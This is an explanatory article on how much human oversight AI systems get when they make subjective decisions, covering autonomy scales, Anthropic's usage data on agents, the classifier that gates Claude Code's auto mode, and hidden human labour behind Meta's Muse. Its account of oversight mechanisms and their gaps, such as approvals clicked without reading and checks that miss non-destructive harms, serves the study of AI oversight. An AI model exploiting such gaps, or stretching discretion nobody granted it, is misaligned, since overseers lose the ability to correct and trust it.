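# Subjective decisions by AI systems and how much human intervention they need

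## What is a subjective decision, and when does an AI system make it alone?

A decision is subjective when the rules and facts leave it open, so competent people could reasonably decide it differently. Examples include whether to waive a refund deadline, whom to invite to an interview, and how much to pay on a doubtful insurance claim. Clerks, managers and caseworkers have long made such decisions, but companies and public bodies now give some to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including those built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

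The amount of human involvement matters because a subjective decision can't be checked against a correct answer, so the person affected may be the only one who notices a bad one. An AI system can also repeat the same bias across thousands of cases in a day, whereas a clerk's bias affects only the customers that clerk serves.

Take a shop that gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes on day 31. She wants her £80 back for a jacket, and she explains that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital. The shop's decision has four parts:

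- The rule is the 30-day window. Under it, the answer is no.
- The facts are the date of purchase, the date of her message and the dates of her hospital stay. Anyone with the right documents can settle them.
- The predictions concern things the shop cannot see: whether this is fraud, and whether she will take her custom elsewhere if the shop refuses. Each has a true answer, even if nobody in the shop knows it yet, and the shop can learn from past cases how often its guesses come right.
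- The judgement is whether a hospital stay is reason enough to waive the deadline. Judgement means weighing considerations that no rule ranks in advance, here sympathy and goodwill against equal treatment of the customers who kept to the deadline.

Two competent managers could disagree about whether to pay the customer. Some ways of making a subjective decision are still wrong, and a manager who refused because of the customer's surname would be incompetent. The word "subjective" describes the decision, which even a coin toss could settle, though badly. It does not imply that an AI system has feelings, experience or a point of view.

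### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses a formal model to distinguish prediction from judgement. A decision-maker chooses an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on both the action and a state of the world θ that she cannot observe. Prediction supplies a signal about θ, such as that a card payment is probably fraudulent. Judgement means working out u, which is how good or bad each action would be in each state. If a bank knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, it would only need to know that it is better to approve honest payments and refuse fraudulent ones, but a bank that is unsure must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest cardholder and how bad it is to approve a thief's payment.

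The refund decision splits the same way. Suppose a fraud model estimates an 8% chance that the customer's hospital story is false, paying a false claim costs the shop £80, and a correct decision costs nothing. Paying then has an expected loss of 0.08 × £80, or £6.40. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.92 times the cost to the shop of refusing an honest customer who was ill. If the shop puts that cost at £5, refusing loses £4.60 on average, so the shop should refuse. If it puts the cost at £40, refusing loses £36.80, so the shop should pay.

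The prediction is 8% both times. The only change is how bad it is to fail a sick customer. That depends partly on forecasts, such as how many sales the shop would lose, and partly on a view about what the shop owes people who fall ill, which more data on fraud cannot settle.

The baseline model of Agrawal and colleagues also shows that prediction can be useless without judgement. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff S and a risky one that pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. Without judgement, she does not know which payoff the risky action would bring in a given state, only that R has probability v. She therefore expects the risky action to pay vR + (1 − v)r in every state. If that is no more than S, she always plays safe, and even a perfect prediction of the state changes nothing. For the shop, the safe action is to refuse under the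 30-day rule. Even a perfect fraud detector would not help a shop that had not decided how to treat honest customers who are a day late.

Two people, or a machine and a person, can divide prediction and judgement between them. In the paper's radiology example, a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody still has to decide whether a biopsy is worth the burden on the patient, and the economists leave open whether that should be the radiologist or someone later in the process.

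They do assume that a human will supply the judgement, because an AI had no way, outside some rudimentary experiments, to work out people's utility functions. That was a fair assumption in 2019, but it looks much weaker now. An LLM will answer the hospital question if asked, and its answer can be described as a prediction, good or bad, of what a sensible person, or this particular shop, would decide. The distinction between prediction and judgement is still the best tool for analysing a decision, but it no longer identifies work that machines cannot attempt.

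### Rules and discretion

Discretion is the authority to decide by one's own judgement within set limits. It is a permission rather than an activity like judgement, so a clerk may have excellent judgement but no discretion.

Organisations grant discretion because rules have faults. The legal scholar Schneider (1992) writes in *Discretion and Rules* that broadly applicable rules are bound to be incomplete or ambiguous, to fail in some cases and to be unfair in others. Discretion eases those faults, but it dilutes the advantages of having rules and can be abused. It arises either because a rule is vague or because someone has the power to make exceptions. As an example of a vague rule, an article at Econlib on Barry Lam's work on law enforcement contrasts a numerical speed limit with the "basic speed law" of most US states, which forbids driving faster than is safe for current road conditions.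 An officer who enforces the basic speed law has to interpret it, and no drafting could fully remove that need. The refund deadline is clear about day 31, so discretion there comes from the power to make exceptions. A shop that gives nobody that power made its subjective decision earlier, when it chose a rule without exceptions, and has none to make on the day.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a distinction that applies directly to the instructions people write for AI systems. His essay "The Model of Rules" describes a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has weak discretion, because he must judge who is most experienced but is bound by a standard and can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, he has strong discretion, because no standard from above controls the choice, though people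 can still call it foolish or unfair. Dworkin also called discretion "weak" in another sense, when nobody has the power to reverse an official's decision.

A shop can give an AI system weak or strong discretion in a single line of text. "Waive the deadline in exceptional circumstances" gives weak discretion, while "Offer up to £50 in goodwill as you see fit" gives something close to strong discretion. A reviewer can ask whether a decision about the deadline was correct, but has much less basis for checking a goodwill offer.

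Dworkin wanted to show that judges have only weak discretion in hard cases, against H. L. A. Hart's view that judges must sometimes choose an outcome because the law doesn't settle the case. Someone who agrees with Dworkin could object that many "subjective" decisions have a right answer that is hard to find. That may be true, but a decision still counts as subjective here if competent people with the same file could reasonably disagree. Giving the file to several of them would show whether they disagree.

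### What changed with language models

With older software, people made all the decisions beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues recount that in the artificial intelligence of the 1960s and 1970s, human experts wrote rules and programs followed them. This worked for chess and for factory robots in controlled settings, but by the 1980s it was clear that such systems could not cope with the complexity of many real settings. Machine learning programs instead find patterns in example data and use them to predict.

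Each technology would handle the hospital refund differently. A rules program compares two dates and rejects the request or passes it to a clerk. A machine-learning model might add a fraud score, with a cut-off chosen by somebody at the shop. Choosing the cut-off takes judgement, because it sets how many honest customers the shop will turn away to stop one dishonest one, but that person made the judgement once, for everybody. An LLM can read the customer's message, the hospital letter and the instruction about exceptional circumstances, and give a yes or no on this particular case.

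If the LLM also has access to the payment system, it can carry out the answer. An AI system that can act through tools, for example by issuing a payment or sending a message, is called an AI agent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes systems that combine language capabilities with tools, memory and adaptive decision-making. These systems can plan and act on open-ended tasks with limited human direction, whereas traditional software typically follows a fixed path.

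AI companies sell agents to make subjective decisions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) compares a traditional rules engine to a checklist and an LLM agent to an experienced investigator, who can spot suspicious activity even when no clear rule has been broken. It advises developers to look first at work that has resisted automation, including work that involves "nuanced judgment, exceptions, or context-sensitive decisions", such as refund approval. This is a vendor's account of what its product suits, and it is not evidence that the product decides refunds well.

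The same guide's advice on writing instructions, however, leaves less for the model to decide. OpenAI tells developers to base instructions on existing policy documents, add conditional steps for unusual cases, and leave no ambiguity. Each such step returns part of the decision to a person. The model still has to decide the cases nobody foresaw, which may well include a hospital stay. In those cases, a rules program would apply its rule anyway or stop, but an LLM will usually give an answer, so it may exercise discretion that nobody at the company knowingly granted.

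### When the decision belongs to the system

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out when an automated output counts as a decision under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. ADM stands for automated decision-making. The guidance defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome that someone or something reaches after consideration or analysis, and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Applying a rule that a human has already set does not count as making a decision. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system then rejects a card of another type, the human made the decision.

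In the ICO's contrasting example, a lettings platform's system analyses an applicant's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", then allows or blocks the lease of a high-value property. The system has made a decision because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person. The ICO may still change this wording. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions among work still to come.

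The check on the refund date is like the payment-card example, while an agent that weighs the customer's hospital stay against her record of returns is like the lettings example. The ICO's category is wider than that of subjective decisions. It includes a video service's choice of what to recommend, and presumably a risk score with a cut-off that a person chose, where the system predicts and most of the judgement happened earlier. It is also narrower in one respect, because data protection law concerns decisions about people, and an agent may use just as much judgement when it picks a supplier.

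Whether the system decides alone depends on what part people play in the decision, and three terms describe the possibilities. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, as when the agent drafts "refund, £80" and a clerk confirms it. With a human on the loop, the agent pays or refuses by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in or watches the individual decision. Human Rights Watch sorted autonomous weapons in much the same way in a 2012 report, by whether a human must start an attack, can abort it or has no part in it. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" in a different sense, for people who help to train a model. Researchers have finer scales of autonomy, but these three terms are enough to describe who decided the refund.

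They are also more precise than "a human was involved", which a company could truthfully say in each of the following situations.

| What the person does | When | Can she change this refund decision before it takes effect? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the policy and builds the system | Months earlier | No | Out of the loop |
| Types in the order number and the hospital dates | Just before | No | Out of the loop |
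| Approves or rejects the agent's proposal | Before the customer hears | Yes | In the loop |
| Watches decisions as they happen | During | Only if she notices in time | On the loop |
| Checks one decision in fifty afterwards | Days later | No | Out of the loop |
| Hears the customer's complaint | After the refusal | No, though she may reverse it | Out of the loop at the time |

Under UK law, the test is whether human involvement was "meaningful", and the ICO's draft does not accept design work, data entry or occasional spot checks as enough. Design work, for example, ends long before the system is used on any particular customer. The draft does accept the involvement of an HR manager who looks at the records from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. Organisations seem to find this standard hard to apply in practice. In the accompanying impact assessment,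 the ICO (2026) notes evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Appeals are easy to overrate as a form of human involvement, because a person considers only the decisions that someone challenges. The ICO describes a bank whose system sets credit limits from customers' profiles in real time, with no human review unless the customer challenges the outcome. It treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. The shop's complaints desk has the same limit. If the woman who was in hospital accepts the refusal and keeps the jacket, nobody at the shop considers whether her reason was good enough.

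## How is an AI system's independence measured, and how far has it grown?

Researchers describe an AI system's independence by its autonomy level, meaning how far it may proceed without a person's decision or approval. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" form a rough scale. Engineers have had finer scales since the 1970s, when they needed to decide how much a remote-controlled machine should do by itself.

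### From ten levels to five roles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation also applies to other decisions, such as whether a clerk should grant a refund. At level 1 the clerk decides with no help. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the clerk approves. At level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 up, it acts without consulting her. It always tells her afterwards at level 7, tells her only if she asks at level 8, decides whether to tell her at level 9, and ignores her entirely at level 10.

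A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, the clerk finds out about a refusal only after the shop has made it, and she may not find out at all.

The scale gives one number for a whole job, although a machine may do some parts alone and leave others to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose one shop's software fetches the order and the hospital letter, estimates the risk of fraud and sends the money after a clerk decides to pay. In another shop, a clerk collects the papers, assesses them and types in the payment, but the software decides whether to pay. The second shop has handed over the subjective decision, even though it has automated only one of the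 four functions and the first shop has automated three.

Software that only prepares a decision can still influence it. If it shortens the hospital letter to "medical document supplied", the clerk has less information to weigh. Parasuraman and his co-authors warn more generally that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, wrote their scale for AI agents. They define five levels by the role that the agent leaves to its user, who is whoever gives it the task. For the refund, take the user to be a clerk who passes the customer's message to the agent:

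- As an operator, the clerk runs the case and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to find the order or summarise the hospital letter. She decides whether to waive the deadline.
- As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent. It checks the dates and drafts a reply while she phones the customer. She can rewrite the draft or take over at any time.
- As a consultant, she gives advice while the agent runs the case. It might ask how much the shop minds about late returns from regular customers. She can ask for changes to the reply, but may have no way to edit it herself.
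- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something that needs her signature. If the shop requires a signature for payments but not for refusals, the agent can turn the customer down without asking anyone.
- As an observer, she can read the agent's log while it pays or refuses. Her only control is an emergency switch that stops the agent altogether, so she cannot rescue one refund.

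For a subjective decision, the largest change comes when the user goes from consultant to approver. A consultant tells the agent the shop's priorities before it reaches an answer, whereas an approver sees only the answer and accepts or rejects it. Feng and colleagues think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and the operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise. They leave open how an agent would reliably identify which actions are important enough to need approval.

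They also propose measuring an agent's level with what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a pass mark, T, a tester repeats the tasks with a user who may approve or reject actions. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to reach T determines its level.

This test has two problems as a measure of independence in subjective decisions. Its pass mark requires tasks with a correct answer to score against, which subjective decisions lack. It also measures how much help an agent needs, not how much freedom its developer has given it. Feng and colleagues themselves insist on that difference, pointing out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can safely run alone on a simple task.

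### Capability, permission and reversibility

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil describe a company procedure that rates what each agent can do separately from what it may do. Each agent has a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed level from A1 to A5. Reviewers choose an allowed level that is no higher than the capability level and at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent does nothing until a person calls on it, the company should redesign the system before using it.

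The paper describes two working systems, each of which the company runs one level below its maximum. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and run the whole job, which makes it C4, but it works at A3, where a person approves its more consequential repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out analyses with tools, which makes it C3, but it is only allowed to advise, which is A2.

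The reasons for the two limits are more useful than the level numbers. People can check the repaired data against a reliable record and can usually undo a repair. They cannot check the advice on oil wells that way, because the right reading of a report often depends on an engineer's judgement. Equipment of the wrong size is also very hard to replace once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no error rates for either system, so the cases show that a company can apply the procedure but not that it prevents harm.

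Permission in this sense is the kind of discretion a clerk has. Even if an agent can read the hospital letter and send the £80 refund, the shop may allow it only to draft the refund.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) also distinguishes who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. It defines "agency" as what a system can perceive and affect, and rates it on its own five-level scale. At the lowest level, a model only reasons about text it has been given. At the second, an agent can use safe local tools, and at the third it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to reverse, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

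The designer of a workflow decides whether an action needs approval, but whether it can be reversed depends on the action itself. A manager's signature on a bank transfer does not make the transfer easier to recall, and an unapproved draft in a queue does little harm because someone can delete it. At ExxonMobil's level A3, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the damage. An agent that pays refunds with human approval and one that edits drafts without it could therefore both be at level A3, although their mistakes would have very different consequences. Even a decision that is easy to reverse, such as refusing a customer's request, will stand if the customer never complains.

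Safin and Balta describe two ways to bring a person into an agent's work. A checkpoint stops the agent at the same step every time, for example before any refund over £50. In an escalation, the agent itself transfers a case to a person because it is unsure or the case is outside its authority. An agent that escalates has no single autonomy level. It might settle a faulty zip alone and pass the hospital case to a clerk, so its level in practice depends on which cases it recognises as difficult.

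The same label can also mean different things. Safin and Balta borrow the five roles from Feng and colleagues, but they let the observer intervene in the agent's work and review exceptions that the agent flags. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer can only switch the agent off. A company that describes its staff as observers could mean either arrangement.

### What agents do in practice

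Scales describe how a system could work, but only data from real use shows how much freedom people actually give it. Any count of agents depends on how the term is defined, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that it has no standard definition. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts any AI system that can act through tools as an agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Anthropic could not link these calls into complete jobs, so it also studied sessions in Claude Code, its own agent for writing software. It had Claude label both sets of data, partly because privacy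 limits prevented its staff from reading the conversations.

Claude labeled 80% of the tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

The 73% includes any form of human involvement, not only approval in advance. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound. But it also acknowledges that its customers may review an agent's work later, in systems it cannot see, so the true figure could also be higher than 73%.

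The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a small share of calls can affect a large share of cases. Suppose that in each case a refund agent makes 19 calls to look up orders, read letters and check the policy, then one more to send the money. Every case then includes a call that is hard to undo, even though such calls make up only 5% of the total.

People were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give the agent more freedom.

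Claude also rated the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that seemed to follow explicit instructions and high scores for agents that seemed to operate independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within each group of similar actions. Routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0, slightly above the 7.7 for trading cryptocurrency for profit, although a status check requires almost no judgement. An agent told to "waive the deadline in exceptional circumstances", on the other hand, might get a low score for following explicit instructions, even though it decides what counts as exceptional. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much judgement an agent exercises.

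Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for at most a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this in its headline, since about half of the calls were for something else. The concentration still limits what we can learn from the study about refunds. A programmer can check code by running it, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust there. Its figures also cover only its own models in late 2025 and early 2026.

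### Has independence grown?

In Claude Code, more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

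Anthropic thinks both increases occur because new users approve each action and so seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

This is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of careful supervision. One common reason for interrupting (17%) was that Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

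These percentages compare newer users with longer-standing ones, so they don't show change over time. To track that, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped. The 99.9th percentile, a duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so independence grew in a few very long jobs but hardly changed in typical ones.

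Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, with the average falling from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, again by Claude's own assessment.

Anthropic concludes from these trends that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half of the time. But METR's tests have no real consequences, and its estimate is based on how long a task would take a human rather than how long the model runs. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. Even if they were, people would still have good reason to check the work of an agent that fails half of its hardest tasks.

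Claude sometimes limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Of the behaviors in the study, this comes closest to an agent returning a subjective decision to a person. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

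A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It extends the period covered, but the evidence still comes from one company's coding product.

### An automated check replaces the approval prompt

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless someone had already set a different default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

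In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

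Before the change, many users had already stopped approving individual steps. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking without reading, and its experiment with paid testers also suggested this.

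Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The difference may not be due only to how carefully they reviewed each, since a rejected plan may have needed only a small change and most single actions were probably harmless. Still, it suggests that people contribute more when they can influence what the agent sets out to do. A shop might likewise get more from a manager who sets the policy on hospital stays than from one who clicks "approve" on every refund.

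On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check would then replace step-by-step approval for many people who use Claude for work other than programming. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a typical action in Claude Code moved from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and the user can see what it did. A machine now checks the action instead of the user. If the share of sessions without manual approval rises after August, part of the rise will come from Anthropic's new default setting rather than from greater trust.

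The classifier also checks for less than a good human approver would. In a refund agent, a similar check might block a payment to an unknown bank account. A polite refusal to a woman who had been in hospital would not trigger the check, because the refusal destroys nothing and stays within the agent's task.

### The people behind Meta's Muse

Meta's personal assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, can send emails, shop and book travel by itself. It can also phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut or ask for a quote. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse*, a Reuters story of 22 September, cites internal posts about a test in which human contractors made some of these calls. Muse passed the request to a trained person, who made the call and saw the request through. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees, who could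 opt out.

A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. She said the AI's rate was lower but gave no figure. Meta brought in people because businesses were rejecting AI callers, according to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?* One employee said that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that Muse was an AI. The gap in success rates is therefore not evidence of poor judgement by the AI.

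The contractors' job was to do the work, not to supervise the agent. A contractor who phones a cable company to negotiate a bill may have to decide how hard to push and which offer is good enough. Employees worried that private information would reach call centres, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during his call. According to The Business Times, the vice-president conceded that Meta should not have started the test without proper disclosure and said that it had "rolled back this feature" for now. A spokesperson said that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and properly disclosed.

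Companies have relied on hidden human labour in assistants before. Media reports estimated that people carried out around 70% of the tasks of M, an assistant that Meta tested about a decade ago. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam) also describes Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make reservations. In 2019, about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller and 15% of the rest needed human intervention, so a person took part in roughly 36% of calls. Perplexity, an AI search company, also acknowledged human oversight of its shopping agent but did not disclose how often people stepped in.

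Hidden human labour makes an AI system's autonomy hard to measure from outside. Someone who asks Muse to book a haircut and later reads a summary of the call could reasonably think the agent did everything. The same problem could affect Anthropic's tool-call data, where a request to "make a phone call" might look fully automatic even if the customer company's system passed it to a call centre.

Anthropic's and Meta's figures don't distinguish decisions that the rules settle from those that the rules leave open. A shop that wanted to know how many subjective decisions its agent made alone would have to identify the cases its policy left open and record whether a person could have changed each answer before the customer received it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 refund requests depend only on the date of purchase, and the other five involve something like a hospital stay. An agent that settles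 the 95 and passes the other five to a person works alone in 95% of cases but makes none of the subjective decisions. If it settled all 100, that share would rise by only five percentage points, but the agent would be making all of the subjective decisions.

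## How good is AI judgement when no answer is provably right?

Suppose the shop has identified the five refund requests in every hundred that its policy doesn't resolve, and its AI agent has decided all five. The manager wants to know whether the agent decided them well, but she has no correct answers to compare its decisions with. Researchers who study such decisions use three substitutes: agreement with a panel of experts, consistency across similar cases, and later outcomes.

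To use a panel, the shop would give the hospital file to ten experienced managers, have them decide separately, and compare the agent's decision with theirs. If eight would pay and the agent refuses, the shop has reason to worry. If they split five to five, there is no majority to compare the agent with. A panel also can't expose a prejudice that all its members share. If all ten managers assume that young customers lie, an agent that shares the assumption will score very well.

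The shop can test the agent's consistency without a panel by resubmitting the same request with a different surname or a few spelling mistakes and checking that the answer stays the same. It should also change something that matters, such as the length of the hospital stay, and check that the answer can change, because an agent that refuses everybody would pass the first check. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that is subjective too when the question is whether a cancelled flight is as good an excuse as a hospital stay.

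Checking a decision against its outcome takes longer. The shop could find out whether the hospital letters were genuine and whether the customers it paid came back. These checks test the predictions behind a decision better than they test the judgement, since you can't tell from sales figures what the shop owes a sick customer. The records are also incomplete if the shop investigates only the claims it paid, because it never learns how many honest people it refused.

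### Bias and noise

A set of judgements can go wrong in two ways, through bias and through noise. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, explains the difference with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots land close together but to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they land all over the target.

For judgements expressed as numbers, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Kahneman gave the formula that connects them in an interview with Clearer Thinking:

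mean squared error = bias² + noise²

It holds because each error equals b + d, where b is the average error and d is the difference between that error and the average. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d². The values of d average zero across the whole set, so the middle term also averages zero. The average squared error is therefore b², which is bias squared, plus the average of d², which is noise squared.

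Suppose a shop pays compensation for damaged parcels, and assume for now that the right amount is always £100. Its clerks pay £100 on average, with a standard deviation of £20. Their bias is 0 and their noise is 20, so their mean squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. A model pays £90 on average, with a standard deviation of £5. Its bias is 10 against the customer and its noise is 5, so its mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125.

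By this measure, the model's error is less than a third of the clerks'. But nearly all its errors are underpayments, which add up to about £10,000 over a thousand customers. The clerks overpay about as often as they underpay, so their total for the same customers comes out roughly right. If the shop knew about the model's bias, it could add £10 to every payment and bring the score down to 25, but there is no such simple correction for the clerks' noise.

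The formula also makes two assumptions about which errors matter, and a shop could reasonably reject both. It assumes that £20 too little is no worse than £20 too much, and that one error of £20 is exactly as bad as four errors of £10.

More importantly, the formula needs a true value, which the example assumed. A purely subjective decision has no true value to subtract, so nobody can calculate its bias. Noise is still measurable, just as someone behind the target can measure how far apart the holes are without seeing the bull's-eye.

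Kahneman and his co-authors measured noise at an insurance company by having underwriters, who set the price of a policy, separately price the same made-up customers. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explained that the measure is the difference between two underwriters' premiums divided by the average of the two. If one asks £725 and the other £1,275, the difference is 55% of the average. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the audit found a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide what to pay on a claim. When the researchers asked 828 executives what difference they would expect, the typical answer was 10%.

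Some of this variation is level noise, the book's term for differences in how strict people are on average. Some is occasion noise, where the same person decides differently on a different day. In *Noise*, a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein say that the largest source is often pattern noise, where two people rank the same cases differently. For example, one judge may be harsh in general but gentle with young defendants. They trace pattern noise to people's values, preferences and tastes.

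Noise across a group of clerks can be unfair even when every clerk's decision is defensible. If competent people can reasonably disagree about a refund, two clerks can give different answers without either making a mistake. But the customer didn't choose her clerk, and she could fairly complain that her £80 depended on who happened to open her message.

An LLM usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can give two different answers to the same customer letter. Sibony and Sunstein write that algorithms are free of noise because the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but this describes a rules program better than an LLM. No two customers write the same letter, so the inputs would differ even without the randomness. Whether an LLM is less noisy than a team of clerks has to be measured.

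### Do models agree with experts?

A common test is whether a model disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this test on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, which had scored other models' attempts to find scientific laws. Five experts re-scored a sample of the decisions without seeing the model's score or which system had produced the answer. On all three kinds of score, agreement between model and expert fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

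This is good evidence that the models can stand in for the experts on that task, but "within the range" can be an easy standard to meet. The two experts who disagree most set the bottom of the range, so one eccentric expert makes it easier for the models to pass.

*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses a stricter method. It leaves out one human grader at a time and compares how close the model and that grader each come to the remaining graders. In one set of results, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as grader 2 on 68% of 19 solutions, while grader 2 was at least as close as the model on 32%. GPT-5.4-mini convincingly beat three of the five graders, which was enough to pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, although one grader came closer to the others than Opus did on most solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat only two of the five. In another set of results from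 the same evaluation, GPT-5.4-mini beat none.

The samples are small, with 13 to 21 solutions per grader. Even so, the same model matched the panel on one set and failed on another. A shop therefore can't assume that a model that agrees with experts on German law, or even on most refunds, will agree with them on hospital stays.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes a way to create a correct answer where there usually is none. When a contract doesn't cover some event, a court may have to supply the missing term, and nobody can check whether the court chose what the parties would have wanted. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which it would matter. They then asked people and models to predict the hidden term from the rest of the contract.

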